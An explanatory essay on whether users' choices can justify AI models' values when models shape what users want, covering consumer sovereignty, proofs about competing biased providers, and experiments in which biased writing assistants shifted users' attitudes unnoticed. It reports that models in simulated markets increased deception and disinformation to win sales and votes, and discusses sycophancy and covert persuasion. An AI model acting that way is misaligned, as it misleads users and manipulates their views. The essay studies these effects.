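# Can User Choice Justify an AI Model's Values If the Model Changes What Users Want?

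## The argument for letting users choose AI values, and what it assumes

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on which people disagree, from abortion to the record of a sitting president. Any answer, or refusal to answer, takes some stance. A model's values are the stances, priorities and limits that show in its answers, whether or not its developer intended them. One proposal is to let users decide what those values should be. Companies would offer models with different values, and people would choose among them much as they choose among newspapers. The proposal judges models by what users want, and assumes that those wants are independent of the models. But models can change what their users think, so it is unclear how far users' choices can justify the values of the models that influenced them.

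Developers currently make most of the decisions about an AI model's values, and few other people have a say. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* described how developers make these choices at every step of training and release. A promise that a chatbot will "respect human life", for example, does not settle how it should talk about abortion. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) used the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" to describe how alignment, the training that steers a model towards human values or preferences, had typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines from a handful of developers. Anthropic has published a constitution of the values it wants its model, Claude, to hold. Andrew B. Hall, a political economist at Stanford, objected in Gilson's interview *A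 ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (2026) that a document the company can change whenever it wants is not an effective safeguard.

Governments are an awkward substitute. In a free society the state does not tell people which ideas they may express, and a state that set chatbots' opinions would come close to doing so. Governments also have their own interests in what models will do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to end Anthropic's Pentagon contract unless the company allowed its models to serve "all lawful purposes", which could have included surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out its technology within six months.

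### Consumer sovereignty

Letting users choose an AI model's values applies the older principle of consumer sovereignty, which holds that consumers' choices should decide what producers make. *Consumer Sovereignty*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that the phrase can also simply describe a free market, where production does respond to what consumers want. The economist William Harold Hutt made the phrase known in his book *Economists and the Public* (1936). According to Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, Hutt later said he had already used it in a manuscript he circulated privately in 1931. For Hutt, consumers are sovereign when they keep the power to demand or refuse goods and do not hand it to political institutions "for authoritarian use".

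Economists have since defended the principle on different grounds. One defence is that people are better off when they get what they prefer, so an economy that follows their choices serves them well. Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, trace this welfare argument to neoclassical economics, which counts an allocation as efficient when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. "Better off" here means better by the person's own preferences.

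Hutt himself had little interest in that. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, reads him as asking who should hold power over production, and why it should be consumers. On this view, consumer sovereignty limits the power of firms, because a firm that ignores its buyers loses them. Hutt's friend Arnold Plant accordingly described the businessman as merely the organising agent of the community of consumers.

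The principle can also be a source of legitimacy, a reason for people to accept an outcome even when they dislike it. Hutt and his circle compared the market to voting, as the American economist Frank Fetter had in 1905 when he described it as a democracy in which every penny carries a vote. In a 1932 letter, Hutt hoped that the public would accept the results of competition once economists showed that, leaving aside the unequal distribution of wealth, they were as valid and impartial as the results of a ballot. But that inequality weakens the comparison because, as Fellner and Spash observe, the richest buyers get millions of votes. Hutt wanted public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes to reduce it. The same worry applies to AI, where a corporation that buys ten thousand subscriptions counts for more than a student on a free plan.

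Hutt knew that other people shape our tastes, deliberately or incidentally. He found much of the popular taste of his day appalling, but he thought a liberal had to tolerate it. In a 1938 textbook, Frederic Benham, another economist from the same London circle, answered worries about advertising by saying that slaves may advise and cajole a monarch, but "he remains a monarch none the less". This works fairly well as a defence of legitimacy, since a voter whom a campaign has cajoled has still voted. It is a much weaker defence of the claim that choice serves welfare. If the slaves have changed what the monarch wants, his getting it is poor evidence that they serve him well. The reply nearly fails as a defence of choice as a limit on power, because the people whom the monarch's orders should restrain have helped to write them.

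### The proposal for AI

Hall argued for user choice in a VentureBeat essay, after Google's Gemini had produced images that showed America's founders as the wrong races and had refused to write policy documents in favour of fossil fuels. He proposed two ways to put users in charge. The first is a marketplace in which journalists, religious groups, civil organisations and anyone else could take an openly available base model, fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) and add the guardrails they prefer (limits on what the model will produce). Users would then pick the version they like each time they use the tool, and the company behind the base model would no longer have to act as an arbiter of truth.

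A marketplace cannot settle everything. Some content is bad enough that a company must block it in every version, and people disagree about which content that is. Hall proposed binding votes on these central guardrails. Users would vote with tokens that could also buy something useful, such as computing time, so they would have to give something up to vote. They could delegate their tokens to experts who explain their votes in public, and earn more tokens by taking part. Companies had already run consultations, but these were one-time events with non-binding results. Hall based the design on experiments in web3, the blockchain start-up sector. He discloses consulting income from Meta and from the investor a16z crypto.

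Kirk and colleagues examined a single model that adapts to each user. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. Under personalised alignment, that probability also depends on who the user is. They compare a marketplace to buying a suit off the rack and personalisation to having one made. The attractions are respect for different ethical and political outlooks, a sense of ownership, and no longer giving everyone the values of a few developers. Among the dangers they list are dependency, the reinforcement of a user's biases, and polarisation. To limit these dangers, they propose that the law forbid the worst content, each company then add its own restrictions, and users adjust whatever remains. They don't claim that a personalised model gives people what they would endorse on reflection.

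By 2026 users have a fair amount of choice, though less than in either plan. They can switch between rival models, including Elon Musk's Grok, which began as an explicitly "anti-woke" alternative. They can also write custom instructions, which the software places before every conversation. Memory features carry details from past conversations into new ones, and it is harder to say that anyone is choosing when a system guesses from old chats that a user likes agreement than when she writes "argue with me" in her instructions. In Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall firmly favored letting users declare their preferences. He built a prototype that gives a neutral answer to a political question and then offers a menu of openly ideological ones.

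Some users do switch AI models because of values. In early 2026, after OpenAI took the Pentagon work that Anthropic had lost, people posted guides for deleting ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude. Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that its free active users had grown by over 60% since the start of the year. It is less clear exactly what these users were choosing. Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after its Super Bowl ads. OpenAI's contract contained limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and some people who left ChatGPT cited a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president.

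### The argument, premise by premise

Its supporters seldom write the argument out in full. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. The right standard for a model's values is what its users prefer.
2. Users' choices among models and settings reveal those preferences.
3. Competition makes providers, the companies that train or deploy models and compete for users, respond to those choices.
4. The preferences do not depend on the models.

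If all four assumptions hold, competition gives models the values they ought to have, or at least values that nobody has imposed.

Much of the criticism would apply even if models did not influence what users want. Taking users as the standard leaves out everyone else a model affects, such as the target of a defamatory image. Hall concedes this, as do Kirk and colleagues, by keeping some limits outside individual users' control. Choices are also an imprecise measure of preferences, because a person picks a chatbot for its price, speed and skill at coding and gets its values along with them. People may also want different things at different moments. In work with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer that Hall describes for Free Systems, Democrats leaned towards left-wing answers and Republicans towards right-wing ones, but both groups liked neutral answers most. Hall suspects that in the moment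 they would still be drawn to a chatbot that told them what they wanted to hear.

The premise about competition is better supported. There is a formal theory of when it holds, and some direct evidence for it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one, meaning one more inclined to side with the user. Participants did not know which model or instructions they had, and they said whether they would want the same chatbot for a later task. They disliked the extra sycophancy, which fits the idea that companies have already tuned their models to the amount users like. Providers do seem to respond to users, though specifically to what users like.

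The remaining premise is that users' preferences do not depend on the models. Economists call preferences endogenous if the system people use them to judge helped shape them, and exogenous, or given, if it did not. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) traces the habit of treating preferences as given back to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine men sprung from the earth like mushrooms, already mature. Treating preferences this way makes economic theory much simpler. But Bowles argues that if an institution affects preferences, economists who ignore that effect cannot accurately predict or coherently evaluate the institution's consequences.

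Suppose a woman could spend the next six months with either a blunt chatbot or a gentle one, and would come to prefer the style of whichever she used. Either way, she would end up satisfied and renew her subscription. Her satisfaction would be real, but it wouldn't help us decide which chatbot has the better values, because either one would have satisfied her.

The obvious way for an AI model to change what users want is through conversation, and experiments on writing suggestions and chatbot conversations measure how strong this effect is. Users' attachment to a model could also change what they want. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out that human goals are not stable, predefined or independent of interactions with AI, although researchers have usually assumed they are. They expect the problem to grow as people form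 lasting relationships with chatbots, because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. They also stress that this can happen without anyone intending it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the subtler possibility that an AI assistant could faithfully pursue a person's stated aim while gradually narrowing her capacity to revise it.

An obvious objection is that everything shapes preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) assembles decades of research showing that what people want changes with age, hunger, tools, friends and even the wording of a survey question. If any outside influence disqualified a preference, no consumer would ever have been sovereign. The premise must therefore be narrower, requiring preferences to be independent of the models being judged, not of all outside influence. A woman who values candour because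 of how her parents raised her can meet this condition, since her parents are not competing for her subscription. The closest precedent is advertising, which economists, most famously John Kenneth Galbraith, argued about for decades.

### Beliefs, attitudes and preferences

"Changing what users want" can mean changing their beliefs, attitudes or preferences, and these changes do not all matter equally. A belief is what a person takes to be true, an attitude is how she evaluates an issue, and a preference is how she ranks her options. Bowles writes in a footnote that he takes aspirin because he dislikes pain, and because he believes that aspirin relieves it and that the white object in front of him is an aspirin. Suppose that someone with a headache consults a chatbot. It might change a belief by telling her that ibuprofen would work better for her. It might change an attitude by persuading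 her that people in general reach for pills too quickly. Or, over many conversations, she might come to mind the pain less than she minds relying on a drug, which is a fairly deep change in preference.

The news about ibuprofen also changes a ranking, since she now prefers it to aspirin. But she still wants pain relief and has only found a better way to get it. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into layers: passing wants, goals that are means to something else, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. A true belief that changes someone's choice of means leaves the deeper layers unchanged. Consumer sovereignty has always allowed for that kind of change, and it is supposed to work better when buyers are informed.

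The same goes for choosing a chatbot. A user who switches models after learning that hers invents references has changed her ranking for a good reason. If the model has misled her about its reliability, her choice no longer reveals what she wants, though accurate information could still correct this. It is worse if months of flattery have taught her to value agreement over candour, because the standard by which she judges models has changed, and more facts about them will not change it back. In practice these cases can be hard to tell apart because, as Fellner and Spash note, the same information may inform one person's existing preferences and shape new ones in someone else.

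Many experiments on AI influence measure changes in attitudes, which may or may not affect which chatbot a user chooses. Someone whose view of the death penalty shifts after talking to a chatbot might still choose purely on price. But Hall, writing for Free Systems, cites research suggesting that users prefer personalised chatbots that share their political views, even though these chatbots leave them less informed. People who choose that way have more reason to keep a model as their views move closer to its opinions.

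## How competition between AI providers could serve users whose values are fixed

There is a good mathematical argument that competition can serve people whose values stay fixed, even when every AI company has its own agenda. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved that a user who chooses among several biased AI models can do about as well as she would with one model built purely to serve her. The proof assumes that the biases differ in the right way, that she reasons extremely well, and that her values stay the same throughout.

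The proof builds on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics about how a well-informed sender can influence a receiver who has a decision to make. The sender commits in advance to a policy for what he will say in each situation. The receiver knows this policy, hears his message and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. She believes only what her evidence supports, but the sender can still steer her because he decides what evidence she gets.

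### Two chatbots with opposite biases

Collina and colleagues describe a doctor who consults medical chatbots sponsored by drug companies. In an example with made-up numbers, 60 out of every 100 patients would do better on drug A and 40 on drug B. The chatbots can tell which drug is right for each patient, but the doctor can't. Her utility, a score for how well things go by her own standards, is 1 when she prescribes the right drug and 0 when she prescribes the wrong one. Company A, which makes drug A, also likes patients to get the right drug, but its own utility rises by 1 whenever she prescribes A and falls by 1 whenever she prescribes B. Company B has the opposite bias.

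| What the doctor prescribes | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, correctly | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Drug A, wrongly | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Drug B, correctly | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Drug B, wrongly | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two biases cancel, so the companies' average is exactly the doctor's utility, although neither company wants what she wants.

If company A had the only chatbot, the chatbot would recommend drug A for everyone. The doctor would learn nothing, prescribe A because it suits most patients, and be right 60 times out of 100. If company B had the only chatbot, it would recommend drug B for all 40 patients who need it and for 40 of the 60 who don't, and drug A for the other 20. The doctor knows this, but when the chatbot recommends B, each drug is equally likely to be right, so she may as well follow the recommendation. She would prescribe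 B to 80 patients and again be right 60 times, the same as with no chatbot.

The doctor can now choose between the two chatbots. If she is using company A's, company B can win her over with one that is right 61 times and still recommends drug B as often as that accuracy allows. Company A then has a reason to offer one that is right 62 times. The companies keep improving on each other's offers until the doctor has a chatbot that is right about every patient. Company B sells less than it would if it had the market to itself, but it earns an average of 0.8 per patient when the doctor gets honest advice, compared with −0.4 when she prescribes drug A to everyone.

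The general game has the same steps. Each provider first commits to a conversation policy, a rule for how its model will respond at any point in any conversation. Releasing a trained model is roughly such a commitment, since retraining is expensive. The user then compares the policies and picks the provider that will help her most on average. She talks to its model for several rounds, works out how likely each possible state of the world is, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Every provider's payoff, even if she didn't pick that provider, depends on her action and the state of the world. Providers therefore compete to influence her action rather than to earn subscription fees.

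The condition on the biases is called market alignment. The user's utility must lie in the non-negative span of the providers' utilities, which means that one can build it by multiplying each provider's utility by a weight of zero or more and adding up the results. In symbols, for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

where *u* is the user's utility, U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities, the *w*s are the weights, *c* is a constant and ε is the largest error. In the doctor's case both weights are ½ and the error is zero. The theorem covers every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no provider could do better by changing only its own policy. In all of them, the user's expected utility is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider would give her.

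The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the market has settled while the doctor still gets some patients wrong. Either company could switch to fully honest advice, and she would move to its chatbot. The switch would change company A's payoff by the improvement in care plus a bias term, which may be positive or negative, and company B's by the same improvement minus that term. Adding the two changes cancels the bias and leaves twice the improvement, which is positive. At least one company would therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption that the market had settled. With more providers, weighting the changes before adding them cancels the biases. The weights have to exist, but nobody has to know what they are.

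The argument fails for a bias that all the providers share. If both companies sold drug A, every weighted sum of their utilities would favour drug A too, and the doctor could stay at 60. This limitation matters for AI because providers that disagree about politics may all still want people to rely more on chatbots.

Whether the companies respond to each other also matters. Suppose the doctor consulted both chatbots, but each company had designed its own as if the other didn't exist. Company A's chatbot would recommend A for everyone, which would tell her nothing. Company B's would recommend B for 80 patients, and she would still be right only 60 times. Collina and colleagues prove the general point with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each unaware of the other. The judge's expected utility is 5/3, compared with 2 if she had full information.

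A user can do better by picking one adviser than by listening to them all. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a policymaker with two experts, each of whom has a small chance of being unbiased. If he hears both, the biased experts can both recommend the policy, and he will be right only about half the time. If he compares the experts' policies for disclosing information and then hears only from the expert with the better one, he always makes the right decision. This result depends on each expert's small chance of being unbiased. Collina and colleagues don't need that assumption, but their cleanest guarantee also applies when the user settles on a single provider. For a user who consults every model, they need further assumptions about how much she could learn from a perfectly aligned model.

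Real users often don't settle on one AI provider. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of active chatbot users, found that over four in five used at least two platforms. But it also found that switching costs are negligible, which supports the theory because the argument depends on users being able to leave for a better model.

Economists have found other settings where competition helps the receiver, and some where it may not. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, studied senders with exactly opposed interests whose messages the receiver sees together. If she has a finite set of actions, she learns enough to choose the best one, except in special cases. But in *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), where the senders have limited budgets, competition helps the receiver in some equilibria and in others leaves her no better off than she would be alone.

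### Many users with different values

The doctor was the only user in her market, whereas AI companies serve millions of people who disagree with each other. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to many users and compares two kinds of market. In the personalised game, a provider can commit to a separate policy for each user, much as a chatbot with accounts and memory can. In the anonymous game, it must offer everyone the same policy, like a company that publishes a model for anyone to download.

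They define two versions of market alignment. The weak version requires each provider's utility to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, so that what the provider wants from one user doesn't depend on what another does. Each user's utility must also be a non-negative weighted sum of the parts that concern her. A drug company that cares about how many doctors prescribe its product can easily meet the first requirement. The strong version is much stricter. Each provider's utility must be a non-negative weighted sum of the users' utilities, and every user must get a positive weight from at least one provider. A provider may care about some users more than others, but it has no aims beyond theirs. Both versions allow small errors.

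In the personalised game, the weak version is enough to protect every user. If a user were doing badly, some provider would gain by offering her a better policy, and it could do so without changing what it offers anyone else. In every equilibrium she therefore does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what the competing providers all know. Only some group of providers has to meet the condition, and the guarantee still holds when new users with unusual preferences arrive. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older finding about price discrimination: when competing firms can charge each customer a different price, they may drive all their prices down to cost.

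A single model for everyone can serve users very badly under the same condition. Here is a version of their proof with concrete numbers. Anna and Ben face the same 20 boxes, one of which holds a prize worth 1. Each may open one box or walk away with 0.1. A blind guess is worth 0.05 on average, so without help they both walk away. Two providers know where the prize is. The first gains 1 if Anna finds it and 2 if Ben walks away, and the second gains 1 if Ben finds it and 2 if Anna walks away.

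With a single public model, a provider tells Ben anything it tells Anna. Each provider earns 1 if both users find the prize and 2 if both walk away. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and it leaves Anna and Ben with 0.1 each instead of the 1 they could have had. Both providers revealing the answer is also an equilibrium, because neither could undo that alone. With private conversations, the first provider would choose to tell Anna, the second would choose to tell Ben, and both users would find the prize.

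Strong market alignment can still protect users in the anonymous market if providers can reveal everything they know. A provider could also use the first round of the conversation to ask each user who she is and then tailor the rest, if losing a round matters little. But this protection is fragile, because a single newcomer with different preferences can give a provider an incentive to withhold information from everyone.

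### Testing the condition on survey data

Both papers tested market alignment on OpinionQA, a dataset that pairs Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys with the answers of language models. In the first paper, Collina and colleagues tried to reproduce individual people's answers by combining those of nine models. The best combination with non-negative weights consistently came closer than any single model, and the fit generally improved as they added models. In a separate test on film ratings, an AI model played 100 slightly different viewers. The best combination of these viewers cut the error by over 70% compared with the best single viewer. A simple average did worse than the best single viewer, so the doctor's case, where equal weights work perfectly, is unusual.

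In the second paper, Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups as the users. They used survey questions from 2017 on gender and health, and from 2021 on the economy and democracy. Adding models again improved the fit for weak market alignment, though each extra model helped less. When they divided people by political ideology, "very conservative" respondents were consistently the hardest to match. Across the different ways of dividing the population, the hardest groups had errors 5–20% above the average.

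The strong condition held less well, with errors roughly 30–40% larger. The anonymous guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that grows when no provider puts much weight on a user. With only one model in the market, the factor for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 with the best model to over 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two models reduced it enormously. On these data, a market with a handful of personalised models looks much safer than a market with one or two anonymous ones.

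This evidence is encouraging but fairly indirect. The theorems depend on the largest error for any action in any situation, while the tests measured average errors, which can be much smaller. A more basic problem is that the condition concerns what providers want users to do, but the survey data record what models answer. A company could train a model to give moderate answers about gun control and still want its users to buy as much of its software as possible.

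### Where fixed preferences enter

In this game, talking to the chatbots may convince the doctor that a patient needs drug B when she first thought he needed drug A, or teach her about a side effect she had never heard of. Only her choice of means changes, as in the switch from aspirin to ibuprofen, so the guarantee still holds. It depends on her learning from the chatbots.

The user's utility function, *u(a, y)*, which scores the results, cannot change. It depends on her action and the state of the world, not on the conversation. The proof uses *u* to determine which provider she picks, to define a perfectly aligned provider, and to cancel the biases, and it must be the same *u* each time.

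Suppose instead that months of conversation with company A's chatbot change what the doctor cares about. Drug A is one pill a day and drug B is three, and she comes to value this convenience for its own sake, so much that prescribing A is worth an extra 2 to her whatever it does for the patient. She still knows which drug each patient needs, but she now prescribes A to all 100. She is right 60 times by her old standard, the same as without the competition, even though she is doing as well as she can by her new one.

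This does not violate the guarantee. The doctor's new utilities for the four rows of the table are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are company A's payoffs plus 1. Market alignment therefore holds perfectly, with all the weight on company A, because she now wants what company A wants. If company B's chatbot had changed her in the opposite direction, she would prescribe B to everyone, be right 40 times by her old standard, and satisfy the condition just as well. The theorem guarantees that users will do well by the utility function they have, so if a provider can supply that function, the guarantee is compatible with almost any set of prescriptions.

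There are two good replies in defense of the theorem. One is that the doctor could see the change coming. If she knew at the start that company A's chatbot would make her prize convenience, and judged that outcome by her present values, she would see it as a chatbot that gets 40 patients wrong and pick a better one. The proof would then hold with her original utility as the standard. This is right, but it requires her to predict how a chatbot will change her values as well as how good its advice is. She must also choose only once, before the change begins. If she reconsiders every month, she will judge each time by the values she has by then.

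The other reply is that she may have been unsure what she valued, and the chatbot helped her find out. The theory can handle this by treating her true tastes as part of the unknown state of the world, so that a conversation about convenience counts as evidence about them. This works when there is a fact about her tastes to uncover. But an ideal Bayesian cannot expect evidence to push her in a known direction. If she expected tomorrow's conversation to make her value convenience more, she should already value it more today. A chatbot that reliably led doctors to prefer drug A, whatever their tastes had been, would not be helping them discover what they valued.

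*Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) instead models a sender who chooses what the receiver learns partly for its effect on her attitude to risk. A run of true stories about rare side effects might make the doctor much more cautious while leaving her beliefs accurate. Most work on persuasion has studied senders who want to influence what the receiver does, and a sender who wants to change her preferences faces a different mathematical problem.

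### Users who reason imperfectly

Even if the doctor's values never changed, the guarantee would require her to reason remarkably well. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the user forms correct beliefs from what she learns and makes the best use of each model. One of their results lets her choose somewhat randomly, taking better actions more often than worse ones, but her beliefs must still be correct given what she has heard.

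In the price war, company B improved its chatbot from 60 correct answers to 61 because the doctor would notice and switch. If she couldn't tell how accurate the chatbots were and chose by how confident or friendly they sounded, company B wouldn't win her business by giving better advice. Both companies could keep their misleading chatbots, and she would still get 60 correct answers.

People may also misread evidence in ways that competition doesn't correct. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies people who hear several interpretations of the same facts and adopt the one that makes those facts least surprising. In one example, an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who correctly assumes a constant chance of success gives the sixth start-up a 57% chance. When a persuader tells her that the entrepreneur changed after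 the second failure, so that only the last three start-ups count, her estimate rises to 80%. She adopts this false story because the entrepreneur's record would have a probability of 8.3% if it were true, compared with 1.7% under the correct assumption.

If a rival persuader wants the investor to stay away, and she is open to any interpretation, she ends up at 50%, where she was before she knew anything about the entrepreneur, rather than back at 57%. Each side has to offer a story that fits the record very well, and under the best-fitting stories the record is unsurprising and therefore uninformative. Similarly, if each of the two drug companies interpreted the published trials to make its own drug look as good as possible, the doctor could end up ignoring the trials and prescribing A to everyone.

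The order in which people hear rival stories can also matter. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) gives the example of a business school that promotes its MBA and an employer that wants to counter the campaign. Whoever speaks first has a better chance of getting the listener to believe their preferred story, can do so with less effort, and may make the listener resistant to later stories. The listener learns the truth only to the extent that it serves the speakers' interests.

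There is some evidence that AI models become less honest when they compete for less careful audiences. In simulated markets, *Moloch's Bargain* found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to people, but deception clearly helped the models win sales and votes, which it could not have done with the ideal doctor.

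Imperfect reasoning also makes personalisation more dangerous. With ideal reasoners and competing providers, private conversations protected Anna and Ben. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give an example with a single persuader, a broker who wants two investors to buy into a fund. One investor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the fund is good, and the other thinks 40%. An interpretation of its past returns that wins over the optimist is too weak for the pessimist, and one strong enough for the pessimist doesn't convince the optimist. The broker therefore can't persuade them both with one public message, but he can persuade them by sending each a different private message.

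## How biased writing suggestions change what users think

In Collina and colleagues' model, the doctor knows how each chatbot behaves before she picks one, and no conversation changes what she values. People who use AI writing assistants are in a weaker position. These tools suggest how to continue a sentence in an email, document or post. In experiments, biased suggestions shifted people's attitudes on public issues, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them.

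### The first experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in a mock-up of a Reddit discussion. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers gave it hidden instructions so that its suggestions praised social media to one group and criticised it to the other. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after a writer paused. Writers could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing.

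Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good for society, and people who wrote with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Paid participants have a reason to accept whatever lets them finish fastest, and this explains part of the result. People who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most closely. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences also moved towards its side, about half as much. Few participants just accepted one suggestion after another. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without help and accepted 11.5% of them whole from the assistant.

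After the writing task, everyone took a survey that included a question about whether social media is good for society. Of the people who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers vary, the favourable assistant moved attitudes by 0.22 and the critical one by 0.19. The opinions in the posts moved by about 0.5, so people's attitudes moved less than half as far as their writing did. The effect on attitudes was real but small by the usual conventions.

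Few participants noticed the bias. When the assistant agreed with a participant's view, only 10% said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When it disagreed, 30% said this, though more than half still called them balanced. Only about a third of the participants it agreed with, and a fifth of the others, thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

One weakness of the experiment is that it did not record participants' opinions before the task. Jakesch and colleagues chose not to ask because people who have committed to an answer tend to stick to it. Instead, they asked participants afterwards what they had thought before the task. These recollections also differed depending on which assistant people had used, by 14% of a standard deviation. A user judging whether an assistant has changed her mind may therefore be comparing her new opinion with a memory that has also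 changed.

### Two larger experiments

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plans in advance. In both, the attitudes of people who had used the biased assistant moved towards its position.

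*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed a question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to make the purpose of the study harder to guess.

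In the second experiment, researchers fixed the weakness in the 2023 design by measuring the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from the more capable GPT-4. The suggestions leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant who had typed "In my view" saw a continuation saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The opinions of people who used the assistant shifted towards the position it suggested, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

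Dolan and Science News both report a shift of almost half a point on a five-point scale, where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. That is nearly a quarter of the distance from not sure to yes. This is a fairly large change for one short essay, particularly on the death penalty, where many people already have firm opinions.

The assistant also influenced people more than a fixed list of similar arguments did, so part of its influence came from something other than the reasons it gave. If the list had worked equally well, one could say that the assistant had merely given people reasons, since a list of arguments is an ordinary way to inform someone.

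Most participants were again unaware that the suggestions were biased or that the suggestions had influenced them. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

### Why warnings failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would protect them, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and debriefed others immediately after it. Neither measure reduced the shift, as their senior author, Mor Naaman, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

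One possible reason is that a general warning gives a writer little to act on. Suppose someone writing about the death penalty reads a true and relevant point about wrongful convictions. Even if she knows the assistant favours abolition, the point is still true, and the warning doesn't include the arguments the assistant left out. A warning that comes afterwards has a further problem, because by then she has written an essay with those points in it and may think of them as her own.

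More specific warnings may work better. Williams-Ceci wondered whether people need to see the warnings while they write, next to the biased suggestions. But the result is evidence against the easiest remedy, a standing notice that an AI model may be biased.

### How co-writing could change a mind

The simplest explanation is that suggestions contain arguments people hadn't considered, but the comparison with fixed text implies that this accounts for only part of the shift. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the work by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, had already drawn that conclusion. Reading alone can still have an effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, and those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its stance.

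Another explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. According to self-perception theory, people partly work out what they think by observing what they say and do, much as an onlooker would. Someone with no firm view on fracking who has just written four sentences against it may conclude that she opposes it. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the same outcome because writing something one doesn't believe is uncomfortable, and changing the belief removes the discomfort. Either theory would explain why an assistant has more influence than a list.

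About 30% of participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment accepted no suggestions, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. They could not have inferred a view from suggestions they had accepted. Williams-Ceci cautiously concluded that mere exposure "may be enough" to shift attitudes. The caution is sensible because these participants chose to accept nothing and may differ from the rest in other ways.

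The suggestions could also have changed users' views by directing their attention. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used an opinionated assistant, replaying their sessions and asking what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People normally start writing by searching their own memory. In these sessions, a suggestion often appeared before the writer had finished searching. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading", one participant said. Writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they themselves thought about social media.

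Participants needed little persuasion to accept a suggestion. One who had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Even people who rejected a suggestion often wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their topic. Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything they disliked, but they could choose only among the ideas they saw.

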